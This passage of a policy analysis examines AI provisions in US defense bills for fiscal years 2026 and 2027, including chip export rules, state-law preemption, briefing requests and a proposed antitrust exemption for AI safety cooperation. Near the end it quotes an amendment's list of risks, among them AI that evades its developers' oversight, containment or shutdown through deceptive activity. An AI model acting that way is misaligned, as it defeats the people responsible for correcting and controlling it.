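The armed services committees' reports for FY2026 also asked for AI briefings. Friedman (2025) reported in *House lawmakers take up FY-26 defense policy bill with amendments* that the House committee added amendments that would require a briefing on steps to integrate AI across the department. Nextgov's *NDAA includes directive for DOD to prioritize use of AI* (2025) describes another request, on mental health, as a directive in the defense bill, but takes the reasoning, that the military suicide rate is "unacceptably high", from the House committee's report. The directive also appears to be report language, though a reader who saw only the headline would probably think that Congress had imposed a legal duty.

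These two requests concern the use of AI. News coverage of a couple of items can't show whether either committee also wrote about frontier models or AGI. Finding out would require searching the reports.

The FY2027 requests show the committees' language more directly. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the cyber subcommittee's print, has eleven items of report language on cyberspace, four of them with AI in the title:

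- a report by December 1, 2026 on using AI to check the department's accounts continuously, since it has never passed a full financial audit;
- a report by March 1, 2027 on Project Thunderforge, which uses AI agents to help military planners test strategies in simulations;
- a report by March 31, 2027 on "edge" AI, which runs on equipment in the field and keeps working when an enemy cuts communications;
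- a briefing, also by March 31, 2027, on the department's strategy for agentic AI.

The requests are specific. The edge AI report must name at least three commercial products worth testing in exercises, and the Thunderforge report must include a plan for moving the project beyond the prototype stage. The word "agentic" appears in three items of the print's report language, always for something the department should adopt or evaluate, but "frontier" and "artificial general intelligence" do not appear there. The print is only one subcommittee's draft, and the committee's full report also covers the other subcommittees' work.

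A deadline in report language can start running before the bill becomes law. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) recorded in July that the House had not yet taken up H.R. 8800 on the floor. The deadline in the audit request was already running, because the committee set a calendar date instead of counting from enactment. An official may therefore have to answer the committee's questions before the bill becomes law, or even if it never does.

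Members proposed more requests at the June markup. The amendments in the House Armed Services Committee's package name their sponsors, which removes some of the usual uncertainty about who wanted an item. Representative Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, asked for a briefing by March 15, 2027 on open-weight models, whose numerical parameters users can download and alter. According to his text, such models can run on the department's own computers, which could make them suitable for secure settings. Representative Salud Carbajal, a California Democrat, asked for a report by March 1 on software security. Carbajal warns in his amendment that AI is rapidly increasing how fast people can find and exploit software flaws.

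Carbajal's request comes closest to treating advances in AI as a source of danger, and it uses none of the newer terms. Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, used report language to follow up on a statute, asking for a report on the department's plan for a national security AI institute under section 224 of the FY2026 act. The act provides the authority for an institute, and at least some of the pressure to act on that authority comes from report language.

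### "Frontier" in the Senate Intelligence Committee's report

The Senate Intelligence Committee's report, published on August 5, 2026, contains the clearest use of "frontier" in the FY2027 reports. Its summary of the bill and its directions to agencies use the word twice and do not mention AGI. Senators Rounds and Kelly, the two supporters of the bill for an AGI steering committee, both sit on the Intelligence Committee and voted for its bill, so it is unlikely that AGI is absent because no member had thought about it.

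One use of "frontier" is in the summary of section 701 of the bill, which would create a pilot program for sharing intelligence with "frontier" AI developers. The other is in a direction on exports. The committee believes that the spread of advanced AI poses "a unique national security challenge" and that one bad export decision could weaken American military and intelligence advantages for years. It directs the Director of National Intelligence to send the President and the intelligence committees a written assessment at least 90 days before the Secretary of Commerce licenses an export of AI technology. The assessment must consider whether the buyer might pass the technology on, especially to China, and how that would affect the United States.

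Section 709 of the committee's bill contains the same duty, but in the report the committee also demands an assessment from the Director 90 days before the United States joins any agreement on AI with a foreign government. The 90-day rule is hard to enforce through a report because the Secretary of Commerce, not the Director, decides on the licenses. If the Director failed to produce an assessment, the report would not stop the Secretary from approving the sale.

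Another of the committee's directions, which sets no deadline, addresses a similar subject without using the word "frontier". The FBI's counterintelligence division and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center must jointly create a strategy for sharing threat information with AI companies and researchers. They should also invite voluntary reports from the companies on foreign attempts to misuse, steal or sabotage AI, including attempts to copy a model's abilities without the company's permission.

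Section 504 of the same committee's 2024 bill, which did not become law, would have let companies report dangers from AI systems themselves. The 2026 direction concerns how foreign adversaries use AI and target it. The committee moved the idea from a bill to a report, which does not need the House's agreement, and narrowed it to foreign threats. More frequent use of the word "frontier" would be poor evidence of that change.

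### A statutory briefing and a requested briefing

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer's briefings show the difference between a duty in law and a request in a report. Section 1534 required the officer to brief Congress on the sandbox task force by August 1, 2026. The cyber subcommittee's print directs the officer to brief the House Armed Services Committee on agentic AI by March 31, 2027.

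The statutory briefing goes to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. The text describes its subject only as "the goals and objectives of the Task Force", so a short talk on what the task force hopes to achieve would probably comply. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the committees use the briefing to ask how successful experiments will move from the sandboxes into daily use, a question the section barely addresses.

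The agentic AI briefing is only for the House committee, and the report language requesting it has less legal force than the act, but the request is much more detailed. The officer is asked to describe the first demonstration results from an AI agent project announced in the January 2026 strategy. The briefing should also identify the most important uses for agents, compare the security and cost of different kinds of cloud computing, name at least five efforts already under way, and explain what is holding up deployment.

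If the officer delivers neither briefing, missing the first breaks a statute, and only another act of Congress could cancel that duty. Section 1534 contains no penalty, however, and outsiders probably have no right to sue. Congress did attach a penalty in section 1509 of the same title, which limits money for a major command-and-control program until the Secretary of Defense delivers a plan for guiding its investments. Congress could have held back some of the officer's budget in the same way.

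The officer would break no law by missing the second briefing. The committee's leaders could drop the request with a phone call or keep pressing for the briefing. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, almost three months before the briefing is due, so a new committee will have to decide whether it still wants the briefing. The duty to give the sandbox briefing, by contrast, does not lapse when the members who voted for it leave.

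The second document is more useful for understanding how these drafters see AI. Section 1534 presents AI as a tool that many staff don't yet know how to use. The agentic AI item begins with the department's ambition to become an "AI-first force" and assumes that agents could help with command, intelligence and the use of firepower. It calls "security and control" critical, but it means control over the department's data and workflows. It does not address what happens if an agent does something its users did not intend. Its vocabulary is newer than section 1534's, but both texts are mainly about getting AI into use.

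### Whether the strongest duties use the newest words

The strictest duties are mostly written without the newer terms. The ban on Chinese AI defines the systems it covers by who made them, while the assessment duty in section 1533 depends on who uses a system and what harm its failure could do. Sections 1533, 1534 and 6602 never mention AGI or frontier AI, and the first two use the definition of AI in section 238(g) of the FY2019 act. Section 1535 mentions both AGI and "frontier" models, but it requires planning and does not restrict anyone's use of AI.

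The subject of a passage seems to influence whether Congress uses new terms at least as much as the document's legal force does. The FY2026 intelligence statement and the House subcommittee's FY2027 report language are both weaker than a statute, yet neither uses "frontier" or "AGI." The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote about frontier AI when it addressed foreign spies and exports, while the House subcommittee wrote mainly about products that the Pentagon might use.

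Drafters also have a practical reason to leave "frontier" out of a strict rule. A purchasing officer can find out whether DeepSeek made a program, and an auditor can check whether 500 people use it. Neither can easily tell whether a model is at the frontier, and the answer may change within months. The word's absence from a ban may therefore reflect the need for a workable rule and be weak evidence of how worried the drafters were.

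The Senate Intelligence Committee changes its terms within a single passage on exports. It explains its concern using the phrase "frontier AI systems", which it stretches to cover advanced chips and even the equipment for making them. When it tells the Director of National Intelligence which exports need an assessment, it instead lists model weights, chips, manufacturing equipment and two numbered categories from the export control rules.

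## AI provisions dropped from the FY2026 bill

In October 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill that would have made American chip makers offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. The act that the President signed in December has no such rule. Republican leaders also hoped that autumn to use the bill to stop states from regulating AI, but the act does not do that either. Only the chip rule seems to have been in a bill that either chamber had passed, though both proposals look like things Congress took out.

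### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, submitted the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill on September 2, 2025. Their text, in the Congressional Record, would have added a section to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It covered sales of advanced chips to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, and to countries that host, or intend to host, those countries' military or intelligence facilities. Before applying for an export license, a seller would have had to:

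1. announce the planned sale where American buyers could see it, with the price and quantity;
2. give Americans at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms;
3. give preference to any Americans who asked.

The seller would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for comparable chips, that it did not expect the sale to cause one, and that the foreign buyer was not getting a better deal than American buyers. The Commerce Department would have had to reject any application without this certification.

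The amendment defines an advanced chip by numerical thresholds that an exporter could check a product against, and it does not use the terms "frontier" or "artificial general intelligence". A chip can qualify by scoring at least 2,400 on a measure of computing power taken from the export rules and at least 1.6 on a related measure of how densely the chip packs that power. A chip with less computing power also qualifies if it moves data fast enough.

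Banks and Warren evidently wanted stricter export controls than they tried to make law, because the nonbinding part of their amendment is harsher than the binding part. In a "sense of Congress" passage, they wrote that the government should deny export licenses for the most powerful chips, those scoring 4,800 or more. The binding section would have let a company sell even those chips to China if no American buyer wanted them first and Commerce then granted the license.

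### Who wanted the rule and who did not

Roger Wicker, the Senate committee's chair, put the chip rule into his own package of changes to the bill. According to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was urging Senate Republicans in late September to drop it. The Congressional Research Service records that the Senate adopted Wicker's package by unanimous consent on October 9. The Senate passed the whole bill that day, and Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) confirms that the bill included the chip rule.

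Any senator could have objected to Wicker's package, but doing so would have further delayed a defense bill that had already been stuck for a month. The 77 senators who voted for the bill therefore accepted the GAIN AI Act, but may not all have supported it.

The House bill had no such rule (Taipei Times, 2025). The House passed its bill on September 10, only eight days after Banks and Warren submitted their amendment, and the House committee had finished its work weeks earlier, so the omission is poor evidence that representatives had considered the idea and disliked it.

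Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a reprinted Bloomberg report, describes a coalition of China hawks and AI safety advocates supporting the measure, with Microsoft and Amazon also in favor. The two companies are among Nvidia's largest customers, and the measure would have given them priority over Chinese rivals in buying chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the White House opposed it.

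Nvidia argued that the rule would restrict competition around the world and was unnecessary, because the company would never deprive American customers to supply foreign ones. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation replied in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked about 12 months ahead in late 2024, and quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling investors that "everything's sold out". The backlog makes Nvidia's assurance harder to accept, though it does not show how much of the American wait was due to sales in China.

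Banks kept revising the text after the Senate passed it. On October 23, he told Bloomberg Government that the changes kept the bill's intent but made it "stronger in a lot of ways" (*Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill*, 2025). On November 6, he introduced a separate bill, the *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), with five cosponsors, including Warren, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton. By December, the negotiators may well have been discussing a stricter text than the Senate had passed.

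Huang visited the Capitol on December 3 and spoke to reporters outside Speaker Mike Johnson's office. Within days, Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that the measure had been dropped from the bill. The report's headline attributes the removal to Nvidia's lobbying. The report is good evidence of who opposed the measure, but it doesn't identify who removed it or establish whether Nvidia or the White House had more influence.

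### What the list of provisions not adopted records

The joint explanatory statement, the negotiators' account of the final bill, is the official source on dropped provisions. The National Academies' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, a compilation of passages that mention the Academies, reproduces excerpts from it. In these entries, the negotiators describe the dropped provision, give its section number, note whether the other chamber had anything similar, and write that the agreement "does not include" it, sometimes adding a comment.

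Section 1551 of the Senate bill would have ordered an independent assessment of how the government protects classified information held by contractors. The negotiators explain that the Pentagon had already begun its own study of security bottlenecks, praise the department for it, and say they look forward to the final report and to discussing it. The committees therefore expect the department to discuss its study with them, but the bill does not legally require it to.

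Section 1627 of the House bill called for a review of health and safety conditions at nuclear missile sites, with a report to Congress within 18 months. The negotiators left this out and instead encouraged the Air Force to keep monitoring the sites, without explaining why that was enough.

For the GAIN AI Act, the standard wording would show that the Senate bill had the provision, the House bill had nothing similar and the final bill left it out, all of which is clear from the bills themselves. The negotiators would have to add any reason themselves, and they had little incentive to write that a company or the White House had talked them out of the provision. Readers who want the reason have to rely on the press.

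The list also covers only whole provisions, so it can miss the loss of an important sentence. If negotiators merge two provisions, they normally report the result as an agreement with changes, even if part of one disappears. The definition of AGI in an earlier version of the bill could be dropped without appearing on the list because the steering committee provision that contained it survived.

### Preemption of state AI laws

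Preemption means federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The House had voted for a form of preemption in May 2025, when it passed a large tax and spending bill containing a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of many state AI laws. Senate Republicans then turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money. According to Orrick's *What Happened to the Big Beautiful Bill's AI Regulation Enforcement Pause?* (2025), the drafters presented the condition as applying to $500 million in new funds, but Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, warned that a "backdoor" extended it to the entire $42.45 billion program. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

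Supporters of preempting state AI laws tried again with the defense bill in November. By then both chambers had passed their versions, and neither seems to have included a preemption section, so Republican leaders would have had to add one during the private negotiations.

The explanatory statement's official list of rejected provisions is based on the versions of the bill that each chamber passed, which the statement defines as "the House bill" and "the Senate bill." A proposal that was in neither version has no section number to cite and does not appear on the list. A researcher who searched the list for preemption and found nothing could wrongly conclude that nobody had tried to include it.

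News reports can mislead in the opposite direction. The technology news site MeriTalk reported that the proposal was "ultimately left out" of the bill. Fox News mentioned its absence right after reporting that the bill also lacked fertility coverage for military families, which both chambers had approved. Both reports are accurate, but they make a failed attempt to add the proposal look like a deletion.

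The negotiators could have added preemption if they had agreed on it. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), an analysis for government contractors, lists six AI-related sections of the act that were absent from the House and Senate drafts. One of them, section 1515, adds AI to the Pentagon's cybersecurity training. Some of the others are in the intelligence division and may come from the intelligence committees' own bills. The absence of preemption therefore shows that its supporters failed to persuade enough of the people who controlled the final text.

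MeriTalk attributes the failure of preemption to strong resistance from both parties, despite support from President Trump and leading Republicans. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, gave a similar account of the bill as a whole. According to the Congressional Record, he told the House on December 10 that Republicans had wanted things that were not in the bill, and that "we got those out" to keep it bipartisan. He did not name preemption, so his remark only suggests that it was one of them.

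The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, counted the moratorium's omission among the bill's conservative wins, although a Republican president had wanted the moratorium. Some conservatives evidently valued states' power to regulate AI, so the omission can't be attributed to Democrats alone.

Trump then turned to an executive order, writing that there "must be only One Rulebook" for AI, and signed it on December 11. The order directs federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court, among other things. Unlike an act of Congress, it cannot displace those laws by itself.

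### Two smaller losses

GovWin IQ found that nearly all the AI provisions in the drafts reached the final act, and named two that did not. The Senate bill would have sped up work on a platform that uses AI to combine information from missile defense systems and give earlier warning of threats. The House bill would have had the Pentagon set up 2 to 12 projects using generative AI for national security.

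GovWin IQ does not explain either omission. Dropping the House provision probably does not reflect a turn against generative AI, since section 547 of the same act orders the Navy to try the technology in training. According to Kraus, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth also launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, a platform that gives the military access to generative AI from companies such as Google and xAI. The negotiators may have thought that the department needed no further push, or they may have objected to the cost or the wording. A count of dropped AI provisions would not distinguish between these reasons.

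### Why negotiators drop things

The GAIN AI Act was most likely dropped because of opposition to its substance. The White House was considering whether to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China, and the Act would have interfered with those sales. However, the administration's opposition does not show that Congress also objected to the Act. The administration's allies in Congress may have been unwilling to fight the President over one section of a bill they wanted him to sign.

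The armed services committees also don't usually handle export controls. The Senate sent Banks's separate bill to its Banking Committee. In the House, export controls belong to the Foreign Affairs Committee, which had advanced versions of three later chip bills by July 2026, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report on Banks's website. The leaders of such committees often expect a say before their subjects go into a defense bill, and any one of them can block a provision even without disliking it, perhaps because the committee wants to write its own.

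Jurisdiction can't be the whole explanation, because the FY2026 act includes the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which is just as far from the armed services committees' normal work. It restricts American investment in Chinese AI, chips and high-performance computing. Kraus notes that it authorizes $150 million a year for two years, about nine times what the Treasury had requested in early 2024 to set up such a program. The negotiators were willing to go well beyond military policy to restrict China's access to American money, but they left its access to American chips to the administration.

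Congress may also drop a provision because of a bargain over something else. House aides told Fox News that a proposed ban on a digital dollar issued by the central bank had become tied to a housing package, and that keeping both would have required unacceptable concessions. The final text does not show this connection. Nobody has described a similar bargain over the GAIN AI Act, but the negotiations were private, so one is possible.

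Sometimes the executive branch acts first and makes a provision look unnecessary, as the Pentagon did with its study of contractor security. Trump's order on state AI laws is different, because he turned to it only after preemption had failed in Congress. Since an executive action may come after a deletion on the same subject, the dates are worth checking before treating the action as the cause.

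A provision can also survive in another form. Lawmakers had proposed a "right to repair" that would have required contractors to give the military the technical data it needs to fix its own equipment. Holland & Knight (2025) explains that the final act instead requires the Pentagon to build a digital inventory of such data, which the law firm calls a compromise. ARI reports that, among the AI provisions, negotiators combined a House section with the Senate's provision for an AGI committee to make section 1535. In both cases, a researcher who searched the act for the original title would find nothing and might record the provision as entirely dropped when part of it had survived.

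### How courts treat failed and deleted text

Because a deletion can have many causes, courts are wary of drawing conclusions from failed proposals. The Supreme Court explained why in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990). The corporation, a federal agency that insures private pensions, had taken over three underfunded plans from LTV, a bankrupt steel and aerospace company. LTV then set up new plans that made up most of what its workers would otherwise have lost. The agency saw this as an abuse of the insurance and ordered LTV to take the old plans back.

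LTV argued, among other things, that Congress had considered but not enacted a provision about such follow-on plans in 1987, and that this suggested the agency lacked the power it claimed. The Court ruled for the agency. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a proposal that does not become law is "a particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute. Several conclusions about Congress's inaction are equally reasonable, including that Congress thought existing law already did what the proposal would have done.

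The GAIN AI Act fits this reasoning closely because it would have amended a 2018 law. If the Commerce Department used its existing powers to ask exporters whether American customers were waiting for the same chips, a chip maker might sue and argue that Congress had refused to allow this in 2025. Under *LTV*, that argument would carry little weight, because some members might have thought that Commerce could already ask such questions, and others might have objected only to requiring it to ask in every case.

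In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court gave much more weight to deleted text, which came from a defense bill. Salim Hamdan, a former driver for Osama bin Laden held at Guantanamo Bay, had challenged his trial by military commission. While his case was pending, Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which barred courts from hearing such challenges by Guantanamo detainees. The government asked the Court to dismiss the case.

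The dispute concerned three neighboring paragraphs. Congress had stated that two of them, which set up a limited form of review, applied to pending cases, but it had not said so for the third, which contained the bar. An earlier Senate draft would have applied all three to pending cases, but the Senate changed it. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a majority of five, held that the bar did not reach Hamdan's case. He thought that Congress's rejection of "the very language" the government needed weighed heavily against its reading. Justice Antonin Scalia, in a dissent that two other justices joined, found the bar clear enough to end the case and objected to the majority's use of legislative history. That October, Congress passed a new law that explicitly applied the bar to pending cases.

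The two rulings can be reconciled. In *LTV*, a later Congress had failed to pass a proposal about an earlier Congress's law. In *Hamdan*, the Congress that enacted the law had changed a few words while drafting it, and the change bore directly on the question before the Court. The enacted text also supported the same reading as the drafting history, since it mentioned two paragraphs and omitted the third.

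AGI in section 1535 is somewhere between the two. The dropped definition, like the deleted text in *Hamdan*, came from an earlier version of the same law. If the Pentagon adopted a much narrower definition, someone might object that the drafters had meant systems able to match people at "most cognitive tasks". The Pentagon could answer that the negotiators removed those words. But the negotiators didn't replace them, so the deletion is better evidence that they didn't want to impose that definition than that they preferred another.

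### What dropped text shows about one chamber

Historians can use dropped text more freely than judges, because no case depends on a historian's reading. The GAIN AI Act is very good evidence of how Banks and Warren saw AI in September 2025. Their opening findings call AI a "transformative technology" and complain that Americans wait months for chips while companies sell to China and other countries under arms embargoes. They treat computing power as a scarce resource that the government should steer toward Americans, and they want small businesses, startups and universities to be able to use AI. Their amendment does not mention national security or the risk that an AI system might escape human control.

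The dropped chip rule is weaker but still useful as evidence about the Senate. Senators passed the bill with the rule in it even though the White House had asked Republicans to take it out, which suggests that restricting chip sales had support beyond the rule's two sponsors. Its deletion two months later doesn't undo that evidence, because the pressure to delete it came partly from outside the Senate. Senator Jim Banks has since gotten different chip limits into the Senate's next defense bill, according to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

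The preemption attempt left no comparable text in the defense bill, so evidence of the view that state laws are an obstacle to American leadership in AI comes from Trump's statements and the budget bill that the House passed in May. The 99 to 1 Senate vote in July is limited evidence of opposition to preemption, because senators were voting on a particular moratorium tied to broadband money. Some of those who voted to remove it may have been willing to support preemption if Congress first set national rules for AI.

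## The unfinished bills for fiscal year 2027

The next defense bill, in which Senator Banks wanted chip limits, had not become law by mid-November 2026. On November 17, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, was still urging lawmakers in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to finish the bill in a form that would not harm the American AI chip industry. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, describes the FY2027 act as "almost done". If the House and Senate do not agree on a text before this Congress ends in early January, both chambers' bills expire and the next Congress has to start again.

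For now, the two main texts are bills at different stages. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the bill that the full House had passed with one that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. A phrase in the Senate bill therefore has the backing of at most 18 senators.

Other documents can make the Senate bill look more finished than it is. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a defense spending bill, describes a 3.6 percent military pay raise as consistent with the "National Defense Authorization Act of 2027 (S. 4784)". A reader who saw S. 4784 mentioned only there would probably assume it was already law.

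### How the bills got stuck

According to the Congressional Research Service, the House committee approved the House bill, H.R. 8800, 44 to 12 on June 4, 2026. On June 30 the House voted down the rule for debating it, 198 to 224. The House adopted a second rule on July 21, 214 to 211, and passed the bill the next day, 216 to 212.

The second rule also required the House to attach a voting bill, the SAVE America Act, to the text it sent to the Senate. The act would impose stricter voter identification requirements, and President Trump had promised to sign nothing else until it reached him (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House text therefore includes an election law that the armed services committees did not write.

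The Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9 on June 10. On July 14, senators voted 50 to 46 to move toward debating it, short of the 60 votes needed. The majority leader left open the possibility of a second attempt.

Support had fallen sharply since the year before, when the committees approved their FY2026 bills 55 to 2 and 26 to 1. Lee attributes the Democratic opposition in both chambers to the war in Iran, and quotes Adam Smith, the House committee's senior Democrat, arguing that to support "anything in the defense area" was in effect to support the war. Smith opposed the bill even though he had released the committee's drafts jointly with its Republican chair in May. The 212 votes against H.R. 8800 are therefore no better as evidence about AI than the 312 votes for the FY2026 act were.

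### Reading the House bill

H.R. 8800 exists in several versions, and the easiest one to find is not the one the House passed. Representatives Rogers and Smith introduced the bill on May 13. The committee replaced everything after the enacting clause with its own text, which it reported on June 15. The House started from that text and allowed 320 floor amendments to be offered. Two days after the final vote, the Congressional Research Service noted that the official text of the passed bill was not yet available, although the committee had posted the adopted amendments. Quotations from the June version may therefore include words that the House later changed.

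The June version is still a good guide to what the House Armed Services Committee wanted. The table lists some of the AI and autonomy sections in the bill the committee reported.

| Section | Subject | What kind of provision |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | Humanoid robots that foreign adversaries produce, develop or control | Ban on buying and using them |
| 230 | Automated tools for checking how well the data in AI systems is protected | Pilot program |
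| 231 | Technology to authenticate a person's authorization of "consequential actions" and show who gave it | Pilot program |
| 328 | AI for managing fuel and aerial refueling in contested areas | Changes to an existing pilot program |
| 834 | Buying autonomous capabilities as a portfolio | Purchasing provision |
| 1086 | The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Regular reports |
| 1089 | Unmanned autonomous systems and formations | Required military doctrine |

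The ban on humanoid robots depends on who made the robot, as the ban on DeepSeek depends on who made the software.

Section 231 is easier to overlook than the refueling program because a search of the headings for "artificial intelligence" would miss it. Under this section, the Pentagon would test ways to establish that a human being authorized an action and to identify that person. Such a record would be useful even without AI, but it matters much more when software can act by itself, and the drafters may well have had AI agents in mind.

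The House proposals also address the reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which suggests a worry that AI will fail or that attackers will exploit it. Another subject is a framework for deploying AI rapidly, which suggests a worry that the Pentagon will move too slowly. Neither worry alone should be taken as the House's view, and the FY2026 act already combined the two in its security rules for contractors.

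Lawmakers may demand reports on AI because they distrust a department and want more information about all its work, rather than because of a particular interest in AI. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon. The committee's bill has signs of this on other subjects. Section 1073 would limit travel money for the Secretary of Defense's office until it submits an assessment, and section 1089E would require a report on the cost of operations in Iran.

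Two ideas that negotiators dropped from the FY2026 bill in 2025 returned in H.R. 8800 within about six months. Section 703 would provide fertility treatment for some members of the armed forces and their dependents, an idea that Speaker Johnson had removed. Section 777 calls for a review of health and safety conditions at Minuteman III missile facilities, much like the one that negotiators had left out. An AI provision that fails this winter could also return, so its absence from the FY2027 act would not show that its supporters had given up.

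### The Senate committee's bill

The Senate bill has a shorter public history. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026) is an original bill, meaning that a committee wrote it instead of amending a bill a senator had introduced. It has no individual sponsor and no earlier numbered version to compare it with. Its text became public when Wicker reported it on June 15.

There is also little debate to consult. The committee and its subcommittees met from June 8 to 10, and according to the Congressional Research Service, only the personnel subcommittee held an open meeting, as in 2025.

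The committee's rules on autonomous weapons and military AI draw partly on language from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Reed is the committee's senior Democrat and could argue for his wording in committee. Coons is not a member, so his language had to reach the committee through someone who is. If those rules become law, it will be accurate to say that the Senate committee adopted their wording, but only partly accurate to say that the committee came up with it.

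Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who sits on the committee, introduced a separate bill, S. 4656, that uses the term "frontier artificial intelligence model", which singles out models by how advanced they are. The committee's rules instead concern weapons and military uses. Rules of that kind could cover an autonomous drone running a small program far less advanced than a frontier model, while a frontier model that only drafts memos might raise no question about weapons.

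Because the markup was closed, it is hard to establish whether the difference reflects a committee decision against "frontier". Gillibrand may have offered her language and lost, traded it for something else, or never offered it. Any recorded vote would be in the committee's report, S.Rept. 119-127, but senators could have settled the wording without one.

The bill's supporters could also try again later. A Senate page from July lists an amendment by Gillibrand to S. 4784, but it gives only her name and the bill number, so it does not show whether the amendment is related to S. 4656. In October, Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported on another Senate bill that would have the Secretary of Defense create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The phrase "commercial frontier AI models" in Vincent's headline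 may be the bill's or the reporter's. Because the October bill came four months after the committee finished its work, its contents can enter the FY2027 act only through a floor amendment or the final negotiations.

### Amendments waiting for a vote

*Senate Resolution 801* (2026), in the Congressional Record, lists the 108 amendments to S. 4784 that senators submitted on July 13, the day before the Senate failed to take up the bill. Each has a note that it "was ordered to lie on the table", which means the clerk keeps it in case its sponsor gets a chance to propose it. The Senate had not accepted or rejected any of them. A vote to table an amendment is a different procedure, which kills the amendment.

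The more promising route was the manager's amendment, a package that the senators in charge of a bill assemble from proposals they are willing to accept. The GAIN AI Act got into the Senate's FY2026 bill this way. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item that the office reposted on July 15, cites several unnamed sources who expected the new package to include three measures on chips:

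- the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a part in decisions about exporting AI chips to countries such as China, and which in this version would ban sales of the most advanced chips for 18 months instead of two years;
- the MATCH Act, which would push allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China;
- the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to keep track of their AI chips abroad, to make smuggling harder.

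The news item describes their inclusion as a sign of broad support among senior senators, which seems fair. The shorter ban shows that somebody had also bargained over the details. But a manager's amendment changes a bill only if the Senate adopts it, and senators could not adopt this one while they were refusing to debate the bill. Banks's office announced that he had secured the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate's defense bill, but this was a weaker achievement than his 2025 chip rule, which the Senate had at least passed.

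The same news item mentions Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse that collects reports of cyber threats and distributes warnings and software fixes. If negotiators drop the House's provisions on reporting AI vulnerabilities, Gold Eagle could be one reason.

### The antitrust exemption

The most striking AI text connected with S. 4784 is amendment 6561, the first of the 108, from Banks and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. It concerns an antitrust problem for AI companies that want to cooperate on safety. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, so two companies that jointly decided to delay a dangerous model could face a lawsuit, even if safety was their only motive.

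The amendment would protect such companies if they were dealing with a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The Congressional Record prints the definition, which covers the potential for AI to:

1. substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
2. disrupt critical infrastructure or cause a loss of control over it, with serious effects on security, the economy or public health;
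3. substantially reduce the ability of its developer, its users or the government to oversee it, contain it or shut it down, including through "deceptive" or "evasive" activity;
4. improve AI's capabilities autonomously, in a way that creates a reasonable risk of any of the first three results;
5. be stolen, weaponized or developed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by an entity that one of them controls, in a way that seriously threatens national security;
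6. be open to unauthorized access that could lead to the first four dangers or that benefits one of those countries.

The exemption would let companies share information or assistance with each other about these risks. It would also let them coordinate to delay or limit the release, use, training or development of AI, provided they first notified the Attorney General in writing of the risk and the scope of the restriction. The paragraph on coordinated delays does not require them to wait for approval.

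The drafters tried to keep companies from abusing this. A company would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, and only an insubstantial part of the exchange could serve any other purpose. If sued, the company would have to prove that it had more likely than not met these conditions. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit other uses of it.

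Another clause rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and exchanges of price information, but it applies only to information sharing, not to coordinated delays. The drafters may have left delays out because an agreement among competitors not to release a product looks much like the conduct the clause forbids, and applying the clause to delays could have undone the exemption.

The amendment shows concern about AI escaping human control more plainly than section 1535 of the FY2026 act does, but neither "frontier" nor "artificial general intelligence" appears in its definitions or exemption. It takes its definition of AI from section 238(g) of the FY2019 act and narrows the subject by listing risky things an AI system might do. That list makes the older definition adequate for a text about AI that improves itself, where a newer term might otherwise have been used.

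In his March letter to Hegseth, Banks raised self-improving AI as a matter of competition with China. By July he was also willing to let American companies slow down together.

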